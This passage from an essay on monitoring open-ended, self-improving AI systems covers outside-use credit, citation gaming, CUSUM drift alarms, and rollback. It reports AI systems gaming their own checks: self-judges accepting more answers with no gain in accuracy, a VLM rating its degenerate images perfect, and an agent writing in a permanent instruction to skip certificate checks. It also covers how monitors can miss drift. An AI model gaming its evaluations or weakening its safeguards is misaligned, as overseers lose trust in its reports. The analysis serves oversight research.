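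An analyst who applies the old rates will forecast a success rate of 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, twice the previous figure. But if the additional early children reflect only ease of copying, their parents still succeed at the old rate of 5%, and the overall rate remains 10%. The success rate among artifacts with an early child has then dropped from 30% to about 13%.

That drop appears in the data only when the new cohort is a year old, so checking a surrogate takes as long as the delay it was supposed to avoid. An analyst knows only how well the surrogate worked for artifacts made a year ago, under the rules the system followed then. Replacing the underlying language model or changing what the site displays can also break the relationship between the surrogate and later use, even if nobody tries to exploit it.

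Operators can limit the damage by using one early measurement to choose parents and reserving others for forecasting, since agents have less reason to inflate a measurement that brings them no reward. They can also choose a small share of parents at random. Early measurements don't affect which artifacts are chosen this way, so following them for the full year shows whether a high early score still predicts later success.

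## Whether reuse inside a system shows value to people

Even a perfect forecast of an artifact's descendants would only predict how the system will use it. A descendant count shows that an artifact helped the system make more of what it makes. A system that has drifted away from what people value still reuses its own work, so its counts can stay high. Evidence of value to people has to come from *outside use*, meaning use by people or institutions beyond the system.

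Suppose a system writes software tools and its operators publish all of them. At first it writes tools for analysing survey data, and universities use them. Then it writes tools that test its own tools, then tools that sort the test results, and then tools that reformat the sorted results. The table covers four cohorts of 200 tools, each followed for six months.

| Cohort | Share the system reused | Descendants per tool | Transfers to other tasks | Tools with outside use |
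|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.5 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 31% | 2.1 | 55 | 17 |
| 3 | 38% | 2.8 | 75 | 4 |
| 4 | 44% | 3.6 | 90 | 0 |

The internal counts rise because the system increasingly sets itself tasks that suit the tools it already has. Correcting for age would not reveal the problem, since all four cohorts are the same age. A neutral model would not reveal it either, because the system picks its tools on merit, and a removal test would also miss it, because the later tools do depend on the earlier ones. Without the last column, an analyst would conclude that the system was improving.

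### Picbreeder without people

A long lineage in the original Picbreeder also recorded human interest. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

At the start of a session, the model (Gemini 2.5 Pro by default) receives 100 images from the archive, 20 each from the top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and random. It branches from one of them or starts from scratch, then selects parents over 20 generations of 15 images and publishes one image with a title. After every five publications, a new instance of the model rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. Each run produced 2,000 images, one per session. Earle and colleagues ran every setting with six random seeds and compared the results with 9,758 images that people had published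 on the original site.

They used four measures:

- *Semantic recall* is how closely the archive's best match resembles each of 1,824 common nouns, on average. (The paper calls this a distance but treats higher values as better, so the figures must be similarities.)
- *Visual coverage* is how widely the images are spread. The analyst picks 100 images that are far apart and finds the smallest radius at which spheres around them contain the whole archive.
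- *Semantic coverage* is the same calculation for one-sentence captions of the images, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.
- *Tree balance* is how evenly descendants divide among branches. Roughly, an image whose ten descendants split five and five between two branches scores 1, a split of nine and one scores 0.47, and a single branch scores 0. The index averages these scores, giving more weight to larger clades.

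| Who chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Default model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The personalities were short instructions, such as a liking for images that evoke campfire smoke. In these settings, each session drew one at random.

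Tree balance doesn't rank archives by value. Random choice scored higher than people and the default model scored lower, so ranking by the index in either direction would put one of them above people. A score close to the human one isn't reliable evidence of value either. The runs with 10 personalities came closest, but in one of them an agent told to look for the red of terracotta clay produced many almost identical red swatches. The index does show that the default model kept branching from the same few images, but an analyst still has to look at the images to judge their value.

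Semantic coverage is more troubling because it is supposed to reflect meaning. With 1,000 personalities it exceeded the human figure by 0.004, which is well within the standard error of 0.013. Yet 10–20% of the images in these archives were noisy patterns that Earle and colleagues found unreadable and that were almost absent from the other settings. The same model chose the images and wrote the captions. If it assigns a different meaning to each noisy pattern, the captions spread out and coverage rises even though a person would see only noise. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, compares the patterns to "fooling" images, which a network recognises with high confidence but people cannot recognise.

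The model's own ratings did not help. In a run where it could see its ten previous steps, the top-rated images were eventually all soda-can lids seen from above, each rated a perfect 5.00, so the ratings alone would not have revealed a problem.

Earle and colleagues also compared the ancestry of two similar car images. The human line passed from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, much like the lineage in Stanley's story. The published images in the machine's line were titled Chrome Bird, Driver's Seat, Dashboard View, Vintage Chrome, Chrome Insignia, Vintage Hood Ornament, Chrome Roadster, Chrome Speedster and Chrome Streamliner. This line reached cars by its second image and stayed there, whereas the human line crossed between unrelated subjects. This is only one pair of lineages, and the model wrote its own titles, which may make its steps look smaller than they were.

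The instructions may also explain some of the difference. Earle and colleagues describe the agents as free of explicit objectives, but the prompt included an instruction to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects, which is a kind of goal. Session lengths also differed. Every machine session lasted 20 generations, while half of the human sessions ended within 11 and one lasted 765. The results depend on the model too, since a newer one, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom-like shapes. Nobody has yet asked a panel of people to judge the archives, which Earle and colleagues leave to future work, so the judgment that the human archive is better rests mainly on the researchers' own impression.

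The machine's selections had some value as starting material. When Earle and colleagues varied single weights in the network behind a machine-bred skull, the results fell between those for the two skulls that Kumar and colleagues had compared. The picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull, but no single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye.

### Counting only descent that ends in outside use

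One remedy is to credit an artifact only if someone outside the system used it or one of its descendants. This requires a log of outside uses that records which artifact each person or institution used. The analyst gives those artifacts a distance of 1, gives their parents a distance of 2 unless they already have a shorter one, and continues back through the archive. An artifact's distance is the length of its shortest path to an outside use, and an artifact with no such path gets no credit.

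Take a cohort of five artifacts, A to E, and suppose that the only outside user is a clinic.

| Artifact | What came of it | Descendants | Distance to outside use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The clinic uses it | 0 | 1 |
| B | G, which the clinic uses | 1 | 2 |
| C | H, which led to G | 2 | 3 |
| D | I, J, K and L, which nobody outside uses | 4 | no path |
| E | Nothing | 0 | no path |

The *outside-use share* is the fraction of the cohort that has a path, here 3/5 or 60%. The average distance is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Counting descendants nearly reverses the ranking by outside use, because D has the most descendants but no outside use, while A has outside use but no descendants.

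Reporting only the average distance can mislead. If H had never led to G, C would have no path, and the average distance would fall from 2 to 1.5 even though no artifact had moved closer to users. One way to account for both distance and missing paths is to give each artifact a credit of γ^(distance − 1), or zero if it has no path, and average over the whole cohort. With γ = 0.6, the cohort scores (1 + 0.6 + 0.36)/5 = 0.39, and losing C's path lowers this to 0.32.

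The share also needs a time limit, such as outside use within twelve months of an artifact's creation. A limit on distance is also sensible, because if somebody uses the last artifact in a lineage of 150, all 150 have a path to outside use, including any that the system made after it began to drift. The share would count them all equally, however remote their connection to that use.

### From papers to patents

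Ahmadpoor and Jones did a large version of this calculation for science in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), linking 32 million research articles to 4.8 million US patents through citations. As Clancy explains in *How useful is science?*, a patent that cites an article is at distance 1 from science, a patent that cites such a patent but no article is at distance 2, and so on. Ahmadpoor and Jones measured each article's distance to the nearest patent in the same way.

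Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 80% of cited research articles link forward to a later patent through a chain of citations, and 61% of patents link back to an earlier article (figures also quoted in *Beyond Patents*, Issues in Science and Technology). These chains were typically two to four citations long. Most of the linked articles were therefore useful to inventors only through other work, and would not be included in a count of direct patent citations.

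The 80% leaves out articles that nobody cited. If 30% of a cohort had no citations, the share for the whole cohort would be 0.7 × 80%, or 56%. A longer path is also weaker evidence. If each link in a path of three had an independent 60% chance of being substantial, roughly the rate that Moravcsik and Murugesan found, all three would be substantial only 22% of the time. An article with many paths is more likely to have one made up entirely of substantial links, but an analyst who accepts any path as evidence will credit almost everything in a densely connected field. Distance is probably more informative than whether a path exists.

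Clancy describes work by Watzinger and Schnitzer in which patents closer to science tended to be more valuable. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger et al., 2024) uses the same measure of closeness to science to estimate how much a patent's reliance on science adds to its private value. These comparisons don't by themselves show that the science caused the extra value, since industries that draw on science may have more valuable patents for other reasons.

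A patent is also an imperfect example of outside use. Companies never turn many of their patents into products, and patent citations mainly mark the legal limits of an invention, so they omit much of what the inventors learned from. Researchers often rely on patents anyway. *Issues in Science and Technology* counted 11 articles that used them among the 15 most relevant to innovation in the journal *Management Science* since 2010. The operators of an open-ended system can get better evidence by recording what people do with an artifact, such as whether a laboratory ran the program or a clinic changed a procedure because of it.

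### What outside use undervalues

People use what they understand and already have a purpose for. If a system's operators rewarded only outside use, they would get many small improvements to familiar products and little basic research.

Novel science does seem to take longer to be recognized, even by other scientists. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 1,056,936 articles from 2001 across all disciplines and measured novelty by whether an article combined earlier knowledge in a new way. Novel articles were less likely to be among the most cited over a short time window, and they typically appeared in journals with lower impact factors than expected. With a sample this large, the pattern is unlikely to be chance. In the long run, highly novel articles were more likely to be among the top 1% by citations, so counting citations for only a few years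 would have undervalued them.

Counting paths answers part of this objection. In the small example, C gets credit although no clinic could have used it, because G could not have existed without the work that C started. But counting paths does not remove the delay in credit. A new cohort of basic research and a new cohort from a system that has drifted may both have an outside-use share of zero, and that number alone cannot distinguish them. A low share therefore justifies having people examine what the system is working on, but not deleting the artifacts.

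Outside use can also overstate value, because people use things that do them no good. A system that produced addictive games, for example, would have a high outside-use share. The share shows only that people have some contact with what the system makes, so operators have to study directly whether people benefit.

Internal counts could replace measures of outside use if they predicted it well enough, and in human science they do predict it. *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege et al., 2019) found that highly cited publications were much more likely to be cited in patents, and that patents building on them were more valuable. This held across disciplines, technologies and time. But many of the scientists who write the citations also care about medicine, industry or teaching, so the count already includes human judgment. In the rebuilt Picbreeder, the model supplied both the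 pictures and the judgment, so the count could not be trusted for that reason. Even among people, the count can become a weaker predictor of outside use once they benefit from the count itself.

### Self-citation and citation rings

Scientists have good reasons to cite themselves, since most build on their own earlier results. But a self-citation can raise a citation count by more than one. *Billions at Stake* (2025) reports Fowler and Aksnes's finding that each self-citation is followed by about three additional citations over five years. Subtracting the self-citations would not remove these additional citations. The finding is a correlation, though, and researchers who often cite themselves may also do more work that others want to cite.

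Italy provides a test of what happens when citations start to decide careers. From 2011, candidates for professorships in most sciences had to pass thresholds based on publications and citations, and self-citations counted. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for a response in the whole country's citations. They defined a country's *inwardness* as

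I = 100 × S/C

where C is the number of citations to the country's papers and S is the number of those that come from papers with an author in the same country. The measure covers citation clubs, whose members cite each other rather than themselves, as long as the members live in the same country.

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% in 2000 to 30.73% in 2016. Most of the increase, 8.29 percentage points, came after 2008, compared with an average rise of about 3.6 points in the other ten countries in the study. Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 research fields. International collaboration can raise inwardness, because a paper with French and Italian authors counts as domestic in both countries, but Italy's collaboration did not grow unusually.

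Baccini and colleagues conclude that strategic citation is the most likely explanation. But they did not identify any clubs or examine individual researchers, and they concede that they have no direct evidence against the alternative that Italian researchers moved to narrower topics. The rise also began slightly before the new rules. This weakens their case only a little, because they assign citations to the year of the cited paper, so a researcher who changed habits in 2011 would have raised the counts for earlier years.

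An open-ended system could report its inwardness, but the figure would start near its maximum. In the software tools example, if each descendant counts as one internal use and each tool with outside use counts as one outside use, inwardness rises from 91% to 96%, 99% and then 100%. The same data look much more alarming as an outside-use share. Even a share that counts only direct use falls from 15% to zero.

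People can produce any reuse count they want by making artifacts that refer to each other. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented a scientist, had ChatGPT write 20 papers under that name, and uploaded them to three preprint servers. The papers cited only each other and nonexistent papers by the same scientist. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations, the total if each of the 20 papers cited the other 19, and listed the profile as the 36th most cited in the field of fake news. The papers' outside-use share would have been zero. More than a year later, Richardson (2025) wrote in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that the site still appeared to have taken no action.

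People can also buy citations from strangers, and these citations look like outside use. Ibrahim and colleagues bought 50 citations, all from five papers, for their invented scientist. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, a post from a publishers' association, describes companies that sell packages of 10, 25 or 50.

In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) studied 2,988 papers from five accounts that they suspected of providing this service. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author received 22 of 27 citations from such groups, and another received 224 of 436. Because of how the site loads its pages, the team captured only about a quarter of the references, so some lists may match only in the part they saw. They also warn that an author who appears in these lists may have bought nothing, since the sellers seem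 to include other authors as camouflage.

Rings are hard to detect from the shape of the network. The leading open method for journals, CIDRE, looks for groups that exchange more citations than a statistical model predicts. In citation stacking, a concentrated stream of citations goes from one journal to another. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, tested CIDRE on 15 pairs of journals that the company Clarivate had named for this practice, and it detected none of them.

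Missing data caused some of the failures, but CIDRE missed two well-documented pairs of journals because of a flaw in its method. It drops a journal if excess citations make up less than 15% of the citations it gives and less than 15% of those it receives. In one pair, excess citations were 83% of what the small journal received but only 5.7% of what its large partner gave. CIDRE dropped the large journal, which left the small one with no excess citations, so it dropped that one too. When Mohasel Arjomandi looked only at citations received, the test was 6 to 14 times as likely to flag a journal that Clarivate had listed as one it had not. It was less good at prediction, flagging one of six journals that Clarivate listed later. A similar test on an archive could miss a large branch that props up a small one.

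A closely connected group of papers is not necessarily dishonest. *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (2026) ranks first a community of 1,079 papers with 8,603 internal citations, 254 times the expected number. That is only about eight per paper, which a small specialty might produce honestly. The study presents the group as a candidate for an audit.

One standard correction is to give less credit to citations from closely related sources. The Eigenfactor, a journal ranking that *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026) describes, discounts a journal's citations to itself and gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. In an open-ended system, operators could similarly discount reuse by the agent that made an artifact. This would stop a single agent from inflating its own count, but it wouldn't show that the artifact is valuable to users,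 because all the counted reuse still happens inside the system. Weighting by prestige has the same problem, since an artifact's prestige also comes from inside the system.

Outside use is a better check as long as it is hard to fake. A download takes almost no effort, whereas a laboratory that rebuilds its workflow around a program has spent time and money. Operators can also inspect a sample of the uses, which would have exposed the citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought. Two of the five papers cited none of their listed references in the text, and the other three left out between 69% and 90%. If an operator checks 30 outside uses at random and all are genuine, probably fewer than 10% of outside uses are fake.

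## Whether delayed credit can warn of drift in time to act

A falling outside-use share can reveal drift that a system's internal counts don't show. But the share falls only after people have had time to take up the new artifacts, and the system keeps building in the meantime. Whether the warning comes early enough depends on how long it takes and how much harm the drift does before people can respond.

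### Adding up the warning time

The warning time W is the sum of three waits:

W = D + N + R

The credit delay, D, is how long the first uses take to appear. N is the extra time before there are enough uses to tell a real fall from bad luck, and R is the time people need to investigate and change course. The warning is in time if the total, W = D + N + R, is shorter than the time the drift takes to do irreparable damage.

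Suppose a system makes 200 artifacts at the start of each month, and 25% of them are eventually used outside it. As in the delay curve used earlier, 20% of these uses begin by the end of month 1 and 50% by the end of month 3. In a normal cohort, about 10 artifacts are then in use after one month and 25 after three. If the system drifts and the eventual rate halves to 12.5% from one cohort to the next, the expected counts drop to 5 and 12.5.

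The analyst raises an alarm if the number of artifacts in use, X, is c or lower. If each artifact has the same independent chance p of being in use at that age, the probability of an alarm is

P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(200, x) pˣ (1 − p)^(200 − x), summed over x from 0 to c

where C(200, x) is the number of ways to pick x artifacts out of 200. With the normal p, this is the rate of false alarms. With p halved, it is the chance of catching the fall.

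| Age of the cohort | Alarm if the count is at most | False alarms | Chance of catching the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 2.6% | 44% |
| 1 month | 5 | 6.2% | 62% |
| 3 months | 16 | 2.9% | 88% |
| 3 months | 17 | 4.9% | 92% |

With false alarms limited to 5%, the one-month check misses the fall more than half the time. The three-month check catches it about 90% of the time, but by then the system has made 600 more artifacts. In this example, D is therefore about one month and N about two. If people need another month to respond, W is four months, and the system will have made 800 artifacts since the first bad cohort. At the lower rate, about 100 fewer of those 800 will ever be useful to anyone outside.

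An operator might well accept that loss, which is mostly wasted computing. Drift towards tools that leak their users' data would be harder to accept, because nobody can take back leaked data. Such harm also spreads through outside use, so the count could stay high, or even rise, while the damage grew. The monitor would also miss rare dangers. If one artifact in 200 were dangerous and everyone avoided it, the share would move by at most half a percentage point.

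A sudden halving is also easier to detect than drift, which is gradual by definition. If a cohort's eventual rate has fallen from 25% to 22%, the three-month check raises an alarm only 15% of the time.

### Accumulating small shortfalls

The analyst can detect a fall sooner by pooling cohorts. Suppose that 35% of uses begin by the end of month 2. Two months after the rate halves, the first two affected cohorts should together have 13.75 artifacts in use, compared with 27.5 at the old rate. An alarm at 18 or fewer would catch the fall about 90% of the time with about 3% false alarms, a month earlier than the single-cohort check. However, the analyst must know which cohort was affected first, because adding normal cohorts to the pool would dilute the fall.

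The statistician E. S. Page published a solution to this problem in 1954, for inspectors who had to notice when a factory's output got worse. The inspector keeps a running total of shortfalls, called a *cumulative sum*, and never lets it drop below zero. For the one-month counts in the example, the total after cohort t could be

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 7 − xₜ)

where xₜ is the cohort's count after one month. The 7 lies between the normal count of 10 and the count of 5 after a halving, so the total usually stays near zero in normal times and climbs after a fall. The analyst raises an alarm when it reaches 5. Counts of 5, 6 and 5 in successive months would take the total to 2, 3 and 5 and set off the alarm, although none of them is low enough to trigger the one-month check with a threshold of 4.

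With these settings, the cumulative sum would give a false alarm about once in 150 months if the system has not changed. After a halving, the alarm comes on average 2.9 months after the system makes the first affected cohort, assuming the total was at zero. Repeating the three-month check every month would take 3.1 months on average, with a false alarm about every 20 months. The cumulative sum is therefore about as fast and gives about a seventh as many false alarms. If real falls are rare, for example once in five years, the three-month check produces about three false alarms for each real one, and people may stop responding.

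The total also helps to date the change. The last time it was zero is a natural estimate of when the fall began, and an operator needs that date to restore an earlier state.

The weakness is that the analyst must choose in advance how large a fall to look for. If the eventual rate fell by one percentage point a month, the total would tend to rise only once the rate dropped below 17.5%, where the expected count is 7. That would take seven or eight months, during which the system would have made about 1,500 artifacts. Replacing the 7 with a 9 would catch smaller falls, but the alarm threshold would also have to rise to prevent too many false alarms.

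### ANNECS and the stalling of POET

Researchers have already used late results to judge whether an open-ended system is still making progress. For *Enhanced POET*, Wang and colleagues introduced a measure called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. To count, a new obstacle course must be neither too hard nor too easy when judged against all the walkers from the run so far, including those in the archive. The system must also eventually solve it, which excludes impossible courses. This second condition makes ANNECS a form of delayed credit, because a course adds nothing until a walker has crossed it.

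In five runs of each system, the median count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the count for Enhanced POET kept rising almost in a straight line. According to Wang and colleagues, the original levelled off because it described its courses with a few numbers for the gaps, stumps and roughness, and so gradually ran out of new ones. Enhanced POET generates the ground with a small evolving neural network of the kind used in Picbreeder, which can produce far more shapes.

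This measure was fast enough to act on. A run of 60,000 iterations takes about 12 days on 750 processor cores. At that pace, the roughly 2,200 iterations that the original POET needed for its hardest courses would take about 11 hours. An operator who stopped only after the measure had stayed flat for 10,000 iterations would still have saved half the run. The delay was short because the same program made and solved the courses, with no outside action needed.

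The count is harder to interpret when it slows without stopping. Enhanced POET's curve also rose a little less steeply after 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues explain that the courses had become harder, so walkers needed more training before the system could create the next ones. The curve alone could not show whether it slowed for this reason or because the system was running out of new kinds of courses to create.

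More importantly, ANNECS measures novelty and solvability but not relevance. The count would keep rising for a system that invented and solved courses that interested nobody. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic might see POET as a meandering, nearly random walk. They reply by describing what the walkers learned to do, such as crossing ground that resembles dried lava and bracing for a landing after a long fall. That is a reasonable answer, but it comes from people watching the walkers, not from ANNECS.

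### Undoing changes that did not pay off

The *success-story algorithm* uses delayed credit to decide which changes to keep. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes it for a program that modifies how it acts and learns. Before each modification, the program saves what it needs to restore the old version. At certain times, it checks whether reward has come faster since each surviving modification than before it.

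Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the surviving modifications. After a check, the following must hold:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The program starts with the most recent modification. If the rate since then isn't higher than the rate since the previous surviving modification, the program undoes the most recent one and repeats the comparison for the one before it.

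Suppose the program modified itself at time 100, when its total reward was 50, and again at time 160, when the total was 95. It is now time 200, and the total is 111. The rates are

- overall: 111/200 = 0.555
- since the first modification: (111 − 50)/100 = 0.61
- since the second modification: (111 − 95)/40 = 0.40

The second modification fails because 0.40 is below 0.61, so the program undoes it. The first one survives because 0.61 is above 0.555.

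An early modification gets credit for all the reward that follows it, including reward it earned only by making a later modification possible. This is the same idea as judging a stepping stone by its descendants. Surviving a check is provisional, because the program retests every remaining modification at later checks.

Choosing when to check is difficult. Suppose the second modification would have brought in an extra 30 units of reward between times 200 and 210. With the usual 4 units from those ten time steps, the total would have been 145. The rate since the second modification would then have been 50/50 = 1.0, compared with 95/110 = 0.86 since the first, so the program would have kept this stepping stone if it had not checked at time 200. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good general rule for timing the checks when nobody knows how late the rewards will come, so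 they let the program learn when to call for one. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, adds that the program learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable.

The algorithm also judges each modification by only one history. If the environment became easier at time 100 for unrelated reasons, a useless modification made at that moment would pass. This is the hitchhiking problem again, and the algorithm cannot solve it by rerunning history. *Goedel Machines* points out that a Gödel machine relies on proofs instead of measured rewards. It would therefore not have to wait for credit.

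The choice of reward matters most when using the algorithm to monitor drift. If the reward is the system's own test score, the algorithm keeps any modification that raises the score, including those that cause drift. Rewarding outside use instead would tend to make it undo modifications that led away from what people want, but only after outside use had failed to occur. The algorithm also restores only the program and can't reverse what the program did to its surroundings in the meantime.

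### How fast current systems work

A three-month wait might have been acceptable when systems changed slowly. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Three months is long enough for 24 such efforts in a row.

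Those agents also built on each other's results. A group of nearly 100 had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved agents there from other problems. It used a coding program to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the rest. Later work could therefore show within days that an intermediate result was useful.

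This search had a fixed target, so it is not an example of drift. Mathematicians had decided long before that the question mattered, and a computer took another 17 hours to check the proof. An open-ended system that picks its own problems could have its proofs checked just as quickly, but the check would not show whether anybody wanted the answers.

METR, an independent evaluation group that spent 11 weeks studying AI development inside Anthropic, gives a broader estimate of research speed. Its November 2026 report estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. At that rate, models improve as much during a three-month wait as they used to in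 5.7 months. The estimate covers one company's models on well-specified tasks and does not measure how fast any system drifts. Anthropic's redactions also limited how much detail METR could give, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR's study also suggests how long R can be. Even with access to internal data and staff, outside experts took 11 weeks to assess how fast one company was moving. A narrower question would take less time, but allowing a month to investigate an alarm and change course does not seem excessive.

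### Why the warning may come too late

The case against relying on delayed credit starts with outside use, the signal that can reveal drift, which does not get faster when the system does. Internal reuse speeds up with the system because programs do both the making and the reusing, but a hospital or laboratory still needs weeks to try out a new tool.

Making more artifacts shortens only part of the wait. If the system in the example made 2,000 artifacts a month instead of 200, a normal cohort would have about 100 in use after one month and a drifting one about 50. The one-month check would almost never miss the fall, so N would shrink to almost nothing and the time to an alarm would drop from three months to one. But the system would make 2,000 more artifacts before the alarm, compared with 600 at the old pace, which would leave more to clean up.

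Drift can also change the system that the monitor is supposed to protect, because later versions of a self-modifying system inherit both the products and the methods of earlier ones. If a change weakens the procedure for testing or undoing changes, waiting for evidence makes the eventual response less effective. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the dangers of systems that can revise their own improvement procedure.

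Before these systems existed, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that open-ended search has its own safety problems, because people want it to be creative but also want to control it predictably. Each reply to the objection about time involves a similar trade-off, since whatever makes the wait safer also restricts what the system can explore.

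### Getting evidence sooner

Delayed credit could calibrate surrogates that warn of drift, instead of serving as the warning itself. But the calibration would be out of date by as long as the credit takes to arrive, and current systems change quickly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version of the model partway through the 88-hour effort. A surrogate calibrated on artifacts from three months ago may therefore describe a system that has since been replaced.

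A surrogate is less reliable if it also guides the system's choices, as two examples from Chen and colleagues show. In one, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy, which the model had no access to, stayed the same. In the other, a robot's changes to its skills kept passing their tests, yet the robot never succeeded at its task. A monitor based on acceptance rates would have shown progress in both cases. Of the 90 studies of self-improving systems that Chen and colleagues examined, only 60% tested the result on tasks not used in selection. Even different tasks are not enough if the same model grades them, because it may make the same mistakes both times.

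Another reply is to ask people directly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. According to the paper, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. In effect, the user monitored the program for drift without having to wait for anyone else to use the rules.

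Nobody could read everything a modern system produces. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, or about 8.5 every second. A random sample can still be enough, because its precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the system's total output. Suppose reviewers normally judge 60% of artifacts to have some understandable purpose, and drift cuts this to 30%. If they review 40 random artifacts and raise an alarm when they find such a purpose in 18 or fewer, they will catch the drift 98% of the time and raise a false alarm 4% of the time when there is no drift. At half an hour per artifact, the review takes 20 hours of work, and it can start the day the artifacts appear.

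Such reviewers would miss many stepping stones, as they would probably have missed Picbreeder's alien face. But the alarm responds to a change in the proportion, and earlier cohorts contained unrecognised stepping stones too, so misjudging individual artifacts does little harm as long as nobody deletes an artifact because a reviewer disliked it. Reviewers may also misjudge whole directions, which is a more serious problem. A system that had moved into useful but unfamiliar mathematics would fail the review just as a drifting one would, and only later use could show which it was.

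Small samples also usually miss rare dangers. If one artifact in 1,000 is harmful, the chance that a sample of 40 includes one is about 4%. An operator worried about single dangerous artifacts has to screen every artifact automatically before release and can't rely on any average.

### Limiting what the system builds in the meantime

Operators can also reduce the harm that occurs during the wait by reserving most of the computing budget for lineages that have already led to outside use and giving the rest a fixed share. If unproven lineages get 20% of the budget in the example, the system adds at most 40 artifacts a month to them. After three months, a drifting unproven branch would contain at most 120 new artifacts, instead of up to 600.

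This cap doesn't stop an established lineage from drifting. A tool that hospitals use can have descendants that nobody needs, and they would still benefit from its good record. A limit on the number of generations since the last outside use would prevent this, but it would also end lineages that take many generations to produce something useful. In Avida, for example, a strict limit on unrewarded steps would have ended the 111-step lineage to EQU if the simpler functions had not been rewarded.

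Self-modifying coding agents already spread their budget in a similar way, based on internal results. Wang and colleagues point out that older systems keep testing a new agent even after it fails nine tasks in a row, while ignoring more promising older agents. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine avoids this. For its final choice, it picks the agent with the highest score at a low percentile of the range consistent with the evidence, so an agent with few tests needs better results to be chosen.

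The same rule could determine when an artifact gets a larger share of the budget. Suppose one tool helped in both of two outside trials and another helped in 60 of 100. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, there is a 5% chance that the first tool's true rate is below 37% and a 5% chance that the second's is below 52%. A rule based on the fifth percentile would give the second tool a larger share and test the first one further. This protects against early luck, but a new direction would need many trials before it could get a larger share.

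### Responding to an alarm

An alarm shows only that fewer artifacts are in use than expected, so the first step is to look for harmless explanations. The log may have stopped recording some users, or reuse may be taking longer without becoming less common. Both checks need only the existing records and can start within hours. Meanwhile, the operator can stop the system from expanding unproven lineages, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

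The repeated three-month check produces about three false alarms for each real one, so an alarm from it alone has about a 25% chance of being real. If the human review of 40 artifacts also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of those in the count, that chance rises to about 90%. It would be reasonable to slow the system after the first alarm and wait for the second before undoing months of work.

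The operator needs the old branches to undo the work, which is another reason not to prune an archive. If the cumulative sum was last zero four months ago, the operator can restart from artifacts made before then. Restoring an archive this way is easiest when the system has changed only its prompts, tools and code. Ren and colleagues note that such changes are usually easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights.

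Once a system has drifted, continuing from its current state with better feedback may not be enough to correct it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave the hyperagents system coding tasks that involved websites with unverified security certificates. The part of the agent that writes modifications added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks too, even after further evolution on a clean set of tasks. The clean tasks presumably created no pressure to remove the instruction, since skipping the check does not make a program fail.

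To remove the instruction, an operator would have to trace it to the agent that introduced it and restart from an earlier agent. The operator would need a record of reading links as well as copying links, in case agents on other branches adopted the instruction too. The operator should also keep the archive, the logs and the restore procedure where the system cannot modify them.

Undoing the work inside the system does not recall artifacts that people are already using. If the insecure code had gone to customers, each of them would have to replace it. An operator could therefore release new artifacts to a small group of users first. The operator would still learn whether anyone finds them useful, but more slowly, because fewer people would be using them.

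### What a test would require

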